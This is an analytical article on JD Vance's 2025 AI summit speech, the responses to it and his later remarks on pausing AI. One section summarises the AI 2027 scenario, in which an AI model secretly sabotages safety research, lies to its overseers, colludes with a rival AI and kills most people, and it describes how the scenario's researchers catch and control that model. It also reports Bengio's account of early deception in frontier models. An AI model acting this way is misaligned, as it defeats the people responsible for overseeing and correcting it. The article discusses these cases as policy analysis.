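# JD Vance on AI safety and AI opportunity

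## What Vance said in Paris in February 2025

JD Vance became vice president of the United States on 20 January 2025. Three weeks later, he told the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments and technology companies in Paris, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not about AI safety. AI safety is work and policy that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, misuse or loss of human control. Vance used "AI opportunity" to mean an approach that prioritizes building, adopting and profiting from the technology. He returned to the subject in a May 2025 interview about whether the United States could pause AI development and in September 2026 replies to AI companies that ask for regulation, but the Paris speech remains his fullest statement.

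### Vance and the AI summits

Before he entered politics, Vance worked mostly as a venture capitalist investing in technology. He grew up in an Ohio steel town, served in the Marines, studied law at Yale and became known in 2016 for *Hillbilly Elegy*, a memoir of the declining industrial region he came from, according to DW's *Who is Vice President JD Vance?* (2025). McKenna (2024), in *Venture capitalists get one of their own with Trump's VP pick*, traced his investing career through three firms in quick succession: Mithril Capital, which the investor Peter Thiel founded; Revolution, where Vance ran a $150 million fund for start-ups outside the usual technology centres; and his own firm, Narya, which raised over $93 million from Thiel, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and others. He won a Senate seat in Ohio in 2022. McKenna also noted that Vance's attacks on Big Tech fit awkwardly with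 the Big Tech figures among his backers. In Paris he sided with start-ups against both regulators and the largest companies.

The summit he addressed was the third in a series. The British government convened the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, took part along with the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, focused on frontier models, the most capable AI models of the time. The participants thought these models could do great, possibly catastrophic, harm if people misused them on purpose or if the models departed from what people intended, which they described as "unintended issues of control". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

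The UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants regarded misuse, loss of control (people no longer being able to correct or stop an AI system) and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing. At the summit, several countries and companies agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do such testing, and the United States set up its own.

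After a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, France took over as host, with India as co-chair, and widened the agenda. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note to EU ambassadors a week before the meeting, lists five topics: AI for public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety now came under "trust", which was no longer the central pillar, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*. Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy for AI, opened the meeting by calling for a move "from science fiction to the real world" of applications, China Daily (2025) reported. The closing statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published and the United States did not sign, devotes one short paragraph to safety, most of which praises the two earlier summits.

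The Paris hosts had changed the summit's focus before Vance arrived, and later hosts have mostly kept the new one. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that some policymakers saw the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, as a natural progression from Paris, where priorities had begun to shift from governance to commerce. This time both the United States and China endorsed the nonbinding declaration. Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva in June 2027 and has chosen prosperity from AI and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI as the summit's priorities (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

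### The speech from opening to close

Vance spoke for fifteen and a half minutes on 11 February. It was his first international address as vice president, according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*. The transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) is 2,364 words long.

After thanking President Emmanuel Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, Vance said that AI safety had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier, but "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." He said that conferences on new technology tended to be too cautious, and that he had never encountered a technology that called so clearly for the opposite. He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly help the firms already in the lead and paralyse one of the most promising inventions in generations. Shivaram (2025), a White House correspondent for the US broadcaster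 NPR, connected the opening with President Trump's criticism of the Biden administration's more cautious approach.

Vance framed safety and opportunity as a sharp choice, which the governments at Bletchley had not done. Their declaration begins with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI, and in it they recognised the case for regulation that is proportionate and favours innovation.

He then announced four points, which the law firm Mintz also lists in *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025): American AI as the world's gold standard, no excessive regulation, no ideological bias, and growth that favours workers.

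Vance said that the United States had every layer of the technology, from chip design through algorithms to applications. He said the administration would make sure that companies built the most powerful systems in the United States, with chips designed and manufactured there. He welcomed other countries as partners and customers, but said that partnership needed international rules that fostered AI rather than strangled it. He asked Europeans in particular to show more optimism.

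Vance then turned to regulation, the subject he spent longest on. He attributed the American lead in AI to an open regulatory environment, and cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, over half of it in the United States. He gave no source for the estimate, and it does not show that light regulation is the cause, since the United States also has very deep capital markets and most of the big technology firms. He said the administration was drafting an AI action plan that would avoid an "overly precautionary" regime and let large and small developers compete on equal terms. He also objected to reports that some foreign governments were considering getting tougher on American technology companies. He said the United States would not accept that, and that it would be a mistake for those countries too.

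### The European rules he named

Vance gave two examples of burdensome foreign rules, both from the European Union.

One was the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services such as social media, marketplaces and app stores. Vance described it as a mass of regulation about taking down content and policing "so-called misinformation". He accepted that governments should protect children from predators online, but not that they should keep adults from opinions officials consider false. The European Commission, which enforces the law, describes it differently in *Digital Services Act* (2025), saying that platforms must explain why they remove a post and that users can appeal. The strictest duties fall on services with more than 45 million users a month in the EU, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

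The other was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations may process and transfer the personal data of people in the EU. It has applied since May 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, according to the Council of the EU's *The general data protection regulation*. Vance said that for smaller firms it meant endless legal costs or the risk of huge fines, and that some had blocked European users.

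Vance never named the EU AI Act, which is a little surprising given the date. The act's first prohibitions had begun to apply on 2 February 2025, nine days before the speech, and its rules for general-purpose models were due that August, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. (The EU has since amended the act, and the rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028.) Vance may well have had the act in mind when he complained of tightening screws. But the laws he named deal with online content and personal data, and have little to do with the dangers that governments discussed at Bletchley. His examples are evidence that digital regulation can be costly, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would cost to test a few frontier models before release, a burden that would fall on a handful of large developers.

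### Hand-wringing, power plants and chips

About seven minutes into the speech, in a passage on energy just after his remarks on the GDPR, Vance delivered its most quoted line: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He continued in the same sentence that it would be won by building, from power plants to the factories that can make the chips of the future. He had just said that the AI industry needed reliable power and good semiconductors, yet too many friendly countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids.

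In that sentence Vance contrasts worrying with building, by which he means physical building. He spent another minute on the theme, saying that AI depended on people who work with their hands as well as on programmers, that it would mostly transform "the world of atoms", and that it could not take off without new energy infrastructure. Someone could agree with all of this and still want the government to test frontier models, because a country can build power stations and examine software at the same time. But the context softens the line only partly, because "hand-wringing" means worry that achieves nothing, and Vance could have made his point about electricity without it. A year later, Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) repeated the phrase without the reference to power plants and contrasted it with the administration's own guidance of April 2025, which told federal agencies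 to give priority to AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient".

Vance said the world faced a new industrial revolution, comparable to the invention of the steam engine or Bessemer steel. He said it would never happen if overregulation deterred innovators from taking risks, or if huge companies came to dominate AI and used it to censor people. He also warned that large firms that ask for safety rules may be acting in their own interest.

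The third point, ideological bias, followed from the remark on censorship. Vance recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He concluded that American AI systems must be free of ideological bias and must never restrict citizens' free speech. Fourth, he promised that AI would make workers more productive without replacing them, and that workers would have a say in major policy decisions.

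### What remained of safety and security

The word "safety" occurs five times in the transcript, twice in the warning about large firms, and Vance never defined it. But he did speak about danger, mostly in terms of security.

Between his third and fourth points, Vance turned to hostile states. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that the administration would block such efforts. It would protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse", work with allies to extend those protections, and close off adversaries' routes to capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He also warned his audience against buying cheap, subsidised technology from such regimes, such as surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, though he named no country. His concern overlaps with the worry about deliberate misuse raised at Bletchley.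 It also supports government restriction, because keeping chips from adversaries requires rules about who may buy them.

Vance closed by describing a sword he had held in Paris the day before, which had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons were "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools of liberty and prosperity in the right ones. He argued that if countries chose to hold themselves back on AI, the loss would extend beyond GDP and the stock market to the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. He said this did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window", "but focus matters", and the focus now had to be on opportunity.

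The sword is a good comparison for misuse, because the harm a sabre does depends on who holds it, and the natural policy is to keep it from enemies. It is a poor comparison for the other danger governments had described in 2023, that an AI system might act against the intentions of the people in charge of it, because a sabre does nothing on its own. Vance did not mention loss of control, catastrophic accidents, the testing of models before release, or the safety institutes. A short address to heads of government has to leave things out, and it would be wrong to infer that he thought such accidents impossible. But these concerns had given the first summit the title he mentioned in his opening.

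### The argument in steps

Vance did not lay out his case formally. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI can bring gains on the scale of an industrial revolution.
2. Those gains will come only if innovators take risks and countries build the power supply and chip factories that AI needs.
3. Precautionary regulation deters innovators and protects established firms from newcomers.
4. If the United States and its partners hold back, they put at risk their prosperity and also the future of free societies.
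5. The serious dangers of AI come mainly from its being in the wrong hands, and governments can meet them by guarding the technology against hostile states.

Therefore governments should concentrate on opportunity for now and keep regulation light.

The first four steps are close to his words. The fifth is a reconstruction from the security passage and the sword story, but the conclusion depends on it or something like it. Large gains alone do not settle how much caution is right, because a technology with the reach of the steam engine might also do harm on that scale. The argument therefore has to assume either that such harm is unlikely or that some other policy deals with it. Export controls and protection against theft might deal with hostile states, but they would not help with a model that its own developer, in a friendly country, could not control.

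"Focus matters" depends on the further assumption that attention to safety comes at the expense of opportunity. The governments that signed the Paris statement took the opposite view, that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". Which view is closer to the truth probably depends on the rule. Compliance rules that drive small firms out of a market fit Vance's view, while a test that catches a dangerous fault before release could spare the industry a disaster and the backlash after it. Vance didn't estimate how likely or how damaging such a disaster would be.

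## How safety researchers, supporters and governments answered the speech

Much of the criticism from safety researchers that week was about the summit and its closing statement, not Vance. But three writers who worry about AI risk did review his speech, and they reached very different conclusions.

### Reviews of the speech

The mildest response came from Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, in *Emergency blog post*. He focused on what had surprised him in the speech, and was pleased that Vance had promised to protect both AI technologies and chips from theft. He took "AI technologies" to mean model weights (the learned numbers in a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) or the secret methods and code behind them. He thought security might do better than safety as a political cause, since neither American party wants China or Russia to steal the country's AI.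 Whether the promise meant anything would depend on details such as the security terms in federal contracts.

Brundage also read Vance's closing remarks on safety generously, as a concession that safety concerns remain. He considered this a stronger acknowledgement than anything in the leaked summit statement. He inferred that Vance might accept very light rules aimed at the most extreme risks, but admitted that Vance had not said so directly. Vance suspected that large companies want safety rules for their own benefit, and Brundage replied that people outside those companies were giving the same warnings. Brundage was most doubtful about jobs. He had helped build a team on the subject, and wrote that nobody had a plan to ensure that AI would assist workers rather than replace them.

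In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the AI analyst and forecaster Peter Wildeford agreed with Vance on more points than he disputed. He accepted that Europe regulates technology too heavily, that the United States should protect its chips and that it should be the partner of choice for other countries. He thought the comparison with the steam engine, if anything, understated AI's importance. But he objected that optimism does not remove the risks. He also saw no evidence for the promise that AI would not replace people, because machines that can do everything a person does, better and more cheaply, generally replace people.

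Zvi Mowshowitz called the speech "suicidal" in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. In his view, building machines smarter and more capable than people is dangerous whoever builds them, a danger that Vance's comparison of AI to a sword did not cover. His claim that Vance opposed precautions of any kind was overstated, since Vance wanted to protect chips and models from hostile states.

Mowshowitz also made a complaint that does not depend on his fears about AI. He wrote that he would at least have understood if the administration had really put building first. Instead, it was threatening tariffs on the processors that AI runs on and banning solar and wind power on federal land.

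He also quoted Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety. Miles wanted governments to be just as bold about fusion, gene editing and space travel, because most technologies fail in ways that people survive. He made an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. This directly answers Vance's comparison with the steam engine, since engineers learned from boiler explosions. Miles's argument works only if a failure of superintelligence could be too large to learn from.

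### Criticism of the summit

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, issued a statement that called the summit a "missed opportunity" and did not mention Vance. He expected AI systems to match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to address keeping democracies ahead, the security risks of AI, and the disruption of work. Vance could have endorsed the first goal, which included control of the chip supply chain. They differed on security risks, because Amodei wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangers, with outside evaluators taking part. Amodei was blunter on the podcast *Hard Fork*, where he predicted that some people at the conference would "look like fools" in retrospect (quoted in Reece, 2025).

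Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, had chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review by about 100 experts that came out shortly before the summit. The organisers left it to a side event. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quoted him as saying that the science showed major risks arising soon enough that leaders had to take them much more seriously, and that the summit had missed its chance. A year later, in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that several concerns had been purely theoretical until that year. Frontier models had since shown early signs of deception and cheating.

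Two other well-known scientists criticized the closing statement. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, said it was weak and ignored security threats (Davies, 2025, *'Devoid of any meaning'*). Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, called its omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Russell again accused governments of failing to act, calling it a "total dereliction of duty" to let companies play Russian roulette with everyone's lives (Fortune, 2026).

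Some of those disappointed by the Paris summit did not want more attention paid to catastrophic risk. The Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also called the summit a missed opportunity in *The Paris AI Summit*, but they welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats. Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, feared that the idea of a global AI race would put narrow industry interests ahead of the public's.

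### The supporters' case

Supporters saw the speech as a long-overdue correction. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed it as a statement of "permissionless innovation", which means that people may develop and release a new technology without prior approval, and governments deal with harms as they appear. This approach is usually contrasted with the precautionary principle, which lets governments restrict a technology before anyone has proved that it does harm.

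R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued that layers of precautionary rules had discouraged innovation and investment across Europe for 25 years. It said that if similar rules held back American companies, China and other autocratic states would fill the gap and gain more influence over what people can say online. R Street gave no figures on investment or the cost of the rules. Its main evidence was Europe's lack of large technology companies, which has several possible causes. Permissionless innovation also assumes that the first accidents will be small enough to correct, which Miles denied for superintelligence.

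Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, Richards (2025) praised Vance for no longer treating AI as "inherently a safety issue". The Chamber accepted some regulation, favouring a risk-based approach that relied mostly on existing law. Richards was more worried about American states than about the EU. Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia were considering laws on the European model, and he wanted Congress to set a single national strategy instead. He said AI was already helping smaller companies to sell and hire more, but he offered no evidence that safety rules had stopped any of them from doing so.

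### Does safety work slow building?

Vance's critics, like the governments that signed the Paris statement, thought that safety helps AI development. They argued that people and businesses adopt a technology when it is reliable and they trust it. Ursula von der Leyen, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, told the same audience that AI needs people's confidence and that "safety is in the interest of business". Jakub Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, added that basic safeguards might prevent a Chernobyl-scale disaster that could turn the public against AI.

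This is plausible, but neither of them showed that safety rules had raised adoption anywhere. Kraus did cite Ipsos polls in which optimism about AI products rose between 2022 and 2024, by 10% in France and Germany and 4% in the United States. Europe's plans for strict rules evidently did not stop optimism from growing there, but the AI Act did not yet apply, and Kraus suggested that people had found the products useful.

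Vance's supporters argue, as he did about the GDPR, that regulation makes it harder for new companies to enter the market, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over many customers and a start-up cannot. Kraus recorded a similar warning from Cédric O, a co-founder of the French AI company Mistral and a former digital minister, who said in 2023 that the AI Act could kill Mistral if compliance cost too much. O had an obvious stake. The lawyers whom IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interviewed after the summit are more useful witnesses, although they too were giving impressions. One found the EU's digital laws too numerous and vague, with enforcement scattered among too many bodies. Another said his small and medium-sized business clients complained of chaos.

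A compliance specialist in the same article pointed out that fewer EU rules can mean more national ones, which is worse for small firms. Von der Leyen defended the AI Act on this ground, saying it gives the EU one set of safety rules instead of 27 national ones. She also said that the number of European start-ups worth over a billion dollars had grown tenfold in a few years. She gave no dates or source, but if she was right, European regulation has not kept new companies out altogether.

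Wildeford noted that every leading company investing billions in AI had by then made a voluntary safety commitment. These companies were still building frontier models quickly, so some safety work is compatible with speed. Binding rules might slow development more, because the companies wrote their own commitments and could decide how much delay to accept.

Kraus also argued for waiting because rules written early may not fit later systems. For example, a law might require one round of tests before release, but future models may go on learning while people use them. He weighed this against the time governments need to build institutions, agree on terms and find ways to verify that others are complying. If capabilities grow quickly, a government that waits for the technology to settle may have no time left to prepare.

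### The governments in Paris

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement. According to *France's AI Action Summit* from CSIS, sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed, including China. They promised to widen access to AI, make it sustainable and study its effects on jobs and energy use, but included few concrete measures.

Davies reported that the US government did not say exactly why it refused to sign. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote that the Americans had reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The week before, when Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, already thought signing would not be in the new administration's interests.

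A British government spokesman said the country had not signed because the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions of national security. He denied that Britain was following the Americans, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Still, the complaint about security was close to what Tegmark had said, and Wildeford was glad that neither Britain nor the United States signed.

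Mowshowitz agreed with the refusal but accused the American delegation of insisting on the omissions that made the text so weak. He quoted the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who said the United States had ruled out any mention of existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The text supports only part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, because it does not mention existential risk but does refer to UN resolutions and to an observatory on AI's energy impact.

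Von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke right after Vance, who had already left. She defended the AI Act, promised to cut red tape and announced €50 billion for AI investment, on top of €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged. DW noted that she used the words "rules" and "regulations" only once. President Macron contradicted Vance more openly, telling the summit that AI needed rules to move forward.

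### Policy after the speech

The Commission made its first retreat on 11 February, the day of the speech, when it adopted a work programme that listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The directive was a proposal to help people sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose technical documents and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the damage. The Commission said it foresaw no agreement among member states. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, told IAPP that industry lobbying was the likelier cause. Dataconomy reported that the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, denied that the Trump administration had forced the decision. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) allowed that American opposition may have played a part, but noted that the proposal was already in trouble. The speech itself can hardly have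 been the cause, since the Commission would have drafted the programme before that day.

Three days after the speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Richards cited this as a sign that other nations were taking the same path as Vance. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would not change. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and would not study bias or free speech. Kraus pointed out that in 2023 the government had pledged research on bias and misinformation. Kyle (2025) took a position much closer to that of Vance's critics than to Vance's own in a letter to a parliamentary committee, writing that Britain could not seize the opportunity of AI without mitigating its risks, and that some of these might come "from the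 models themselves".

The American renaming fits Vance's speech better. In June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The new centre's tasks include resisting "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. But it also tests models, by voluntary agreement with developers, for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, therefore saw the old mission under a new name, whereas Carvao (2025) saw a real shift towards speed and competition. Both have a point, since the testing survived but the department now presented it as a service to industry.

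Vance told the summit that an AI action plan was coming, but work on it had already begun under a presidential order. The White House published the plan in July 2025. Kraus reported that it called AI too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", though it also addressed some risks.

The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk AI, but the cause of that delay is harder to identify. The Trump administration had lobbied against putting the AI Act into effect, according to Kraus, and Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause in its rollout. Pressure from either could have caused the delay.

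Kraus thought the change of administration in Washington was a major reason democracies were paying less attention to AI safety, but not the only one. In late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election, France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models. Mistral was then a few months old, and French politicians hoped it could compete with American companies.

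## Vance on AI 2027 and whether the United States could pause

Three months after the Paris speech, Vance told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist who hosts the podcast *Interesting Times*, that he did not know whether the US government could pause AI if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. A pause is a deliberate halt to the development of more capable AI, by one company, one country or several by agreement. The two men spoke at the US embassy to the Vatican on 19 May 2025, just after Vance's private audience with Pope Leo XIV. The *Times* published the interview two days later as *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*. Most of it was about immigration, with only a short part on AI.

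At the end of a list of worries about AI, Vance said, unprompted, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", and added that he had not listened to the podcast. Neither man named the guest or the paper, but Vance almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors had published in April. On 15 May, Douthat had released a long conversation with Kokotajlo about the scenario, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz also took Vance to mean *AI 2027* in *AI #117*, where he reprinted Vance's remarks on AI at length.

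### The scenario and its two endings

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagine an American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to automate AI research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about two months behind. By September 2027 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-4, and copies of it make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The company's safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is quietly sabotaging their work so that its successor will serve Agent-4 instead of the company. A whistleblower leaks their memo, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and executives. The story splits at the committee's vote on whether OpenBrain should keep using the model.

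In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that hide the warning signs, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself. China, now three months behind and frightened, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the president that America should not stop while it is winning, and the president agrees. The American and Chinese systems later use a peace deal to hide a bargain of their own, and in 2030 the joint system they create kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

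In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, which forces them to write to each other in English. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company then shuts Agent-4 down, restarts older models and trains a new one, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By January 2028 its successor has roughly caught up with the Agent-4 of October 2027, a delay of about three months.

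This is much smaller than a national pause. One company, OpenBrain, goes back to a weaker model and continues its AI research. The government makes up for the lost time by closing the projects of OpenBrain's main American competitors and selling it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. American and Chinese diplomats discuss a joint pause that December, but neither government trusts the other to comply, and no pause results. The two countries don't reach a treaty until July 2028, after superintelligence has arrived, and their AI systems negotiate it.

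AI 2027 includes an unnamed vice president who runs for president in 2028 on the administration's record of keeping OpenBrain from building dangerous superintelligence. Kokotajlo told Douthat that the scenario was a forecast and not a recommendation, and that 2028 now seemed to him a more likely date than 2027.

### What worried Vance

Douthat asked about jobs, and Vance was not very worried. He expected "a relatively slow pace of change" and argued, as in Paris, that technology mostly helps workers instead of replacing them. He gave the example of bank tellers, whom people in the 1970s predicted cash machines would put out of work in huge numbers. Vance said there are more tellers today than when the machines came in, doing somewhat different tasks for decent pay. He thought truck drivers might similarly get more sleep and better wages while the truck drove itself on the motorway.

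Mowshowitz called this a "zombie argument". He accepted that workers move to other tasks when a machine takes over some of their old ones, but only up to a point, because a good enough AI system can take the new job too. He also asked why anyone would employ as many drivers once trucks could drive themselves. Kokotajlo had made the same objection on the podcast that Vance skipped. A cash machine can hand out banknotes but cannot advise a customer on a loan, so tellers could move to that kind of work. Whether the comparison holds depends on how much work remains that AI cannot do. On that question, Vance offered only his expectation that change would be slow. If he is wrong, governments are poorly prepared. Nathaniel Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, said in *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (The Atlantic, 2026) that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's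 effects on work.

Vance was much more troubled by what AI might do to people's private lives. He thought dating apps had already done more damage than people appreciate, and that young men and women were no longer pairing off and starting families. Chatbots could make this worse, because a lonely teenager might come to prefer a program built to deliver "a dopamine rush" to real people, who have wants and needs of their own. Even Mowshowitz, who had little patience for Vance's remarks on truck drivers, thought this was a real problem without easy answers.

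Vance then turned to security, saying the world could wake up "very soon" to find that there was "no cybersecurity" and that bank accounts were no longer safe. (He returned to cyber risk in September 2026, when he replied to the AI companies.) He also imagined AI disrupting communications in space. These dangers are more serious than anything he described in Paris, and he no longer limited them to hostile states. But he had not yet mentioned people losing control of AI when Douthat raised it.

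### The pause exchange

Douthat set aside "the ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control in some way. He had begun to add something about the arms race when Vance answered, "I don't know. That's a good question."

Vance then gave his reason. If the United States took a pause, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" If China didn't pause, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He then moved on to the pope.

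Vance neither endorsed a pause nor ruled one out. Douthat had asked whether the government was able to pause, which depends partly on its legal powers and on whether officials would notice the danger in time. Vance instead addressed whether pausing would be wise if China carried on. He did not dispute that AI might get out of control.

His reply also closely resembles a scene in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's safety team wants to suspend Agent-4, but the company hesitates because a unilateral pause "could hand the AI lead to China". Kokotajlo and his co-authors included that fear because they expected it to drive the race. Vance may have taken the argument from *AI 2027*, though he had been saying much the same for some time.

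### The reasoning in numbers

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how far Vance's question counts against a pause. Suppose the United States values winning the race at 100, a joint pause at 80, a Chinese victory at 20 and loss of control at 0. Suppose too that it has a 70% chance of winning if both countries race and nobody loses control. Such a race is then worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. Let *r* be the chance that people lose control of AI if at least one country races, and assume that a joint pause prevents this while it lasts.

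| | China races | China pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **United States races** | 76 × (1 − *r*) | 100 × (1 − *r*) |
| **United States pauses** | 20 × (1 − *r*) | 80 |

If China races, the United States does better by racing too, whatever the value of *r*, because 76 is more than 20 and the same risk applies to both choices. An American pause might lower the risk, since China would have less reason to hurry. But even if pausing removed the risk completely, it would be the better choice only if racing carried a risk above about 74%.

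If China pauses, racing alone is worth more to the United States than a joint pause only when 100 × (1 − *r*) is greater than 80, which means a risk under 20%. Above that, the United States should pause too. If the realistic alternative to an agreement is a race between both countries, the joint pause is worth more on these numbers even with no risk at all, 80 against 76, because the United States would have a 30% chance of losing the race.

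China might promise to pause and then race in secret. At a risk of 30%, the United States gains 10 points by pausing if China keeps its word (80 instead of 70) and loses about 39 if China cheats (14 instead of 53). It would need to be about 80% sure that China would comply before pausing made sense. Inspections and other checks therefore matter as much as the promise.

Different values would move all these thresholds. The closer someone thinks a Chinese victory comes to being as bad as extinction, the more certainty they will demand before supporting a pause. The table also treats any American pause as giving up the race, which may be too strong if the United States has a comfortable lead and pauses for only a few weeks. But the general result is fairly robust. Vance's question is a good objection to a long pause by the United States alone, but a poor one to a joint pause that each side can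 verify.

### How people read the answer

Mowshowitz, who had called the Paris speech "suicidal", was pleasantly surprised. He thought Vance was "taking the situation seriously" and conceded that a unilateral pause was a lot to ask of a country that believed it might lose. He read Vance as willing to pause if it was necessary and China did the same, and called that an acceptable opening bid, provided the United States actually asked China. That reading is generous, because Vance asked what China would do but did not say what he would do if the answer was favourable.

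Readers of *AI 2027* argued online about whether the interview was a success for the scenario. Some said it had failed completely if its purpose was to make the White House take a pause seriously, since Vance had come away thinking that a pause might harm America in a race with China. They argued that policymakers who have to choose between pausing and beating China will always choose to beat China. Others replied that American officials had thought about technology in terms of competition with China for a decade, long before *AI 2027*, so they thought it remarkable that a vice president had discussed a pause at all without dismissing it.

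The second reading fits the evidence slightly better. Vance was already thinking about the race before the interview, so his concern about China does not prove that the scenario backfired. But Douthat introduced the idea of a pause, and Vance committed himself to little by answering "I don't know" to a friendly interviewer.

### Vance on the race with China

Four days earlier, Vance had sounded far more certain. In a radio interview, he told the conservative host Glenn Beck that the administration's approach to AI was "full pedal to the metal". The Blaze's *'Full pedal to the metal'* says the interview took place on a Thursday. It fell between President Trump's speech in Riyadh on 13 May and the papal Mass on 18 May, so the date must be 15 May 2025, the same day Douthat released his conversation with Kokotajlo.

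Vance told Beck that the United States was ahead of China by "probably 12 months, maybe two years" in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent, according to the transcript in The Glenn Beck Program's *JD Vance*. He thought this lead was small and that America might never regain it if China caught up. He worried specifically about AI that helps design weapons and guide missiles, and he compared falling behind to fighting with muskets against M-16 rifles.

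On this view the danger lies in coming second, but in *AI 2027* coming first is dangerous too, because the winner may not control what it has built. Vance's estimate of the American lead also matters to whether the United States could pause. In the scenario, OpenBrain is only two months ahead when the committee votes, and its detour uses up the whole lead. A country that was one or two years ahead could spend three months on caution and still be ahead, unless its rival stole the technology in the meantime. Vance instead concluded from his estimate that America had to hurry.

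His emphasis was slightly different in July 2025 on *All-In*, a podcast by four technology investors, including David Sacks, then the administration's AI adviser. In All-In's *Winning the AI Race*, he said China was a useful benchmark, but that focusing too much on the comparison could become "a crutch" and distract Americans from building good things. He also said that if regulation let China catch up, Americans should blame their own leaders, not the Chinese.

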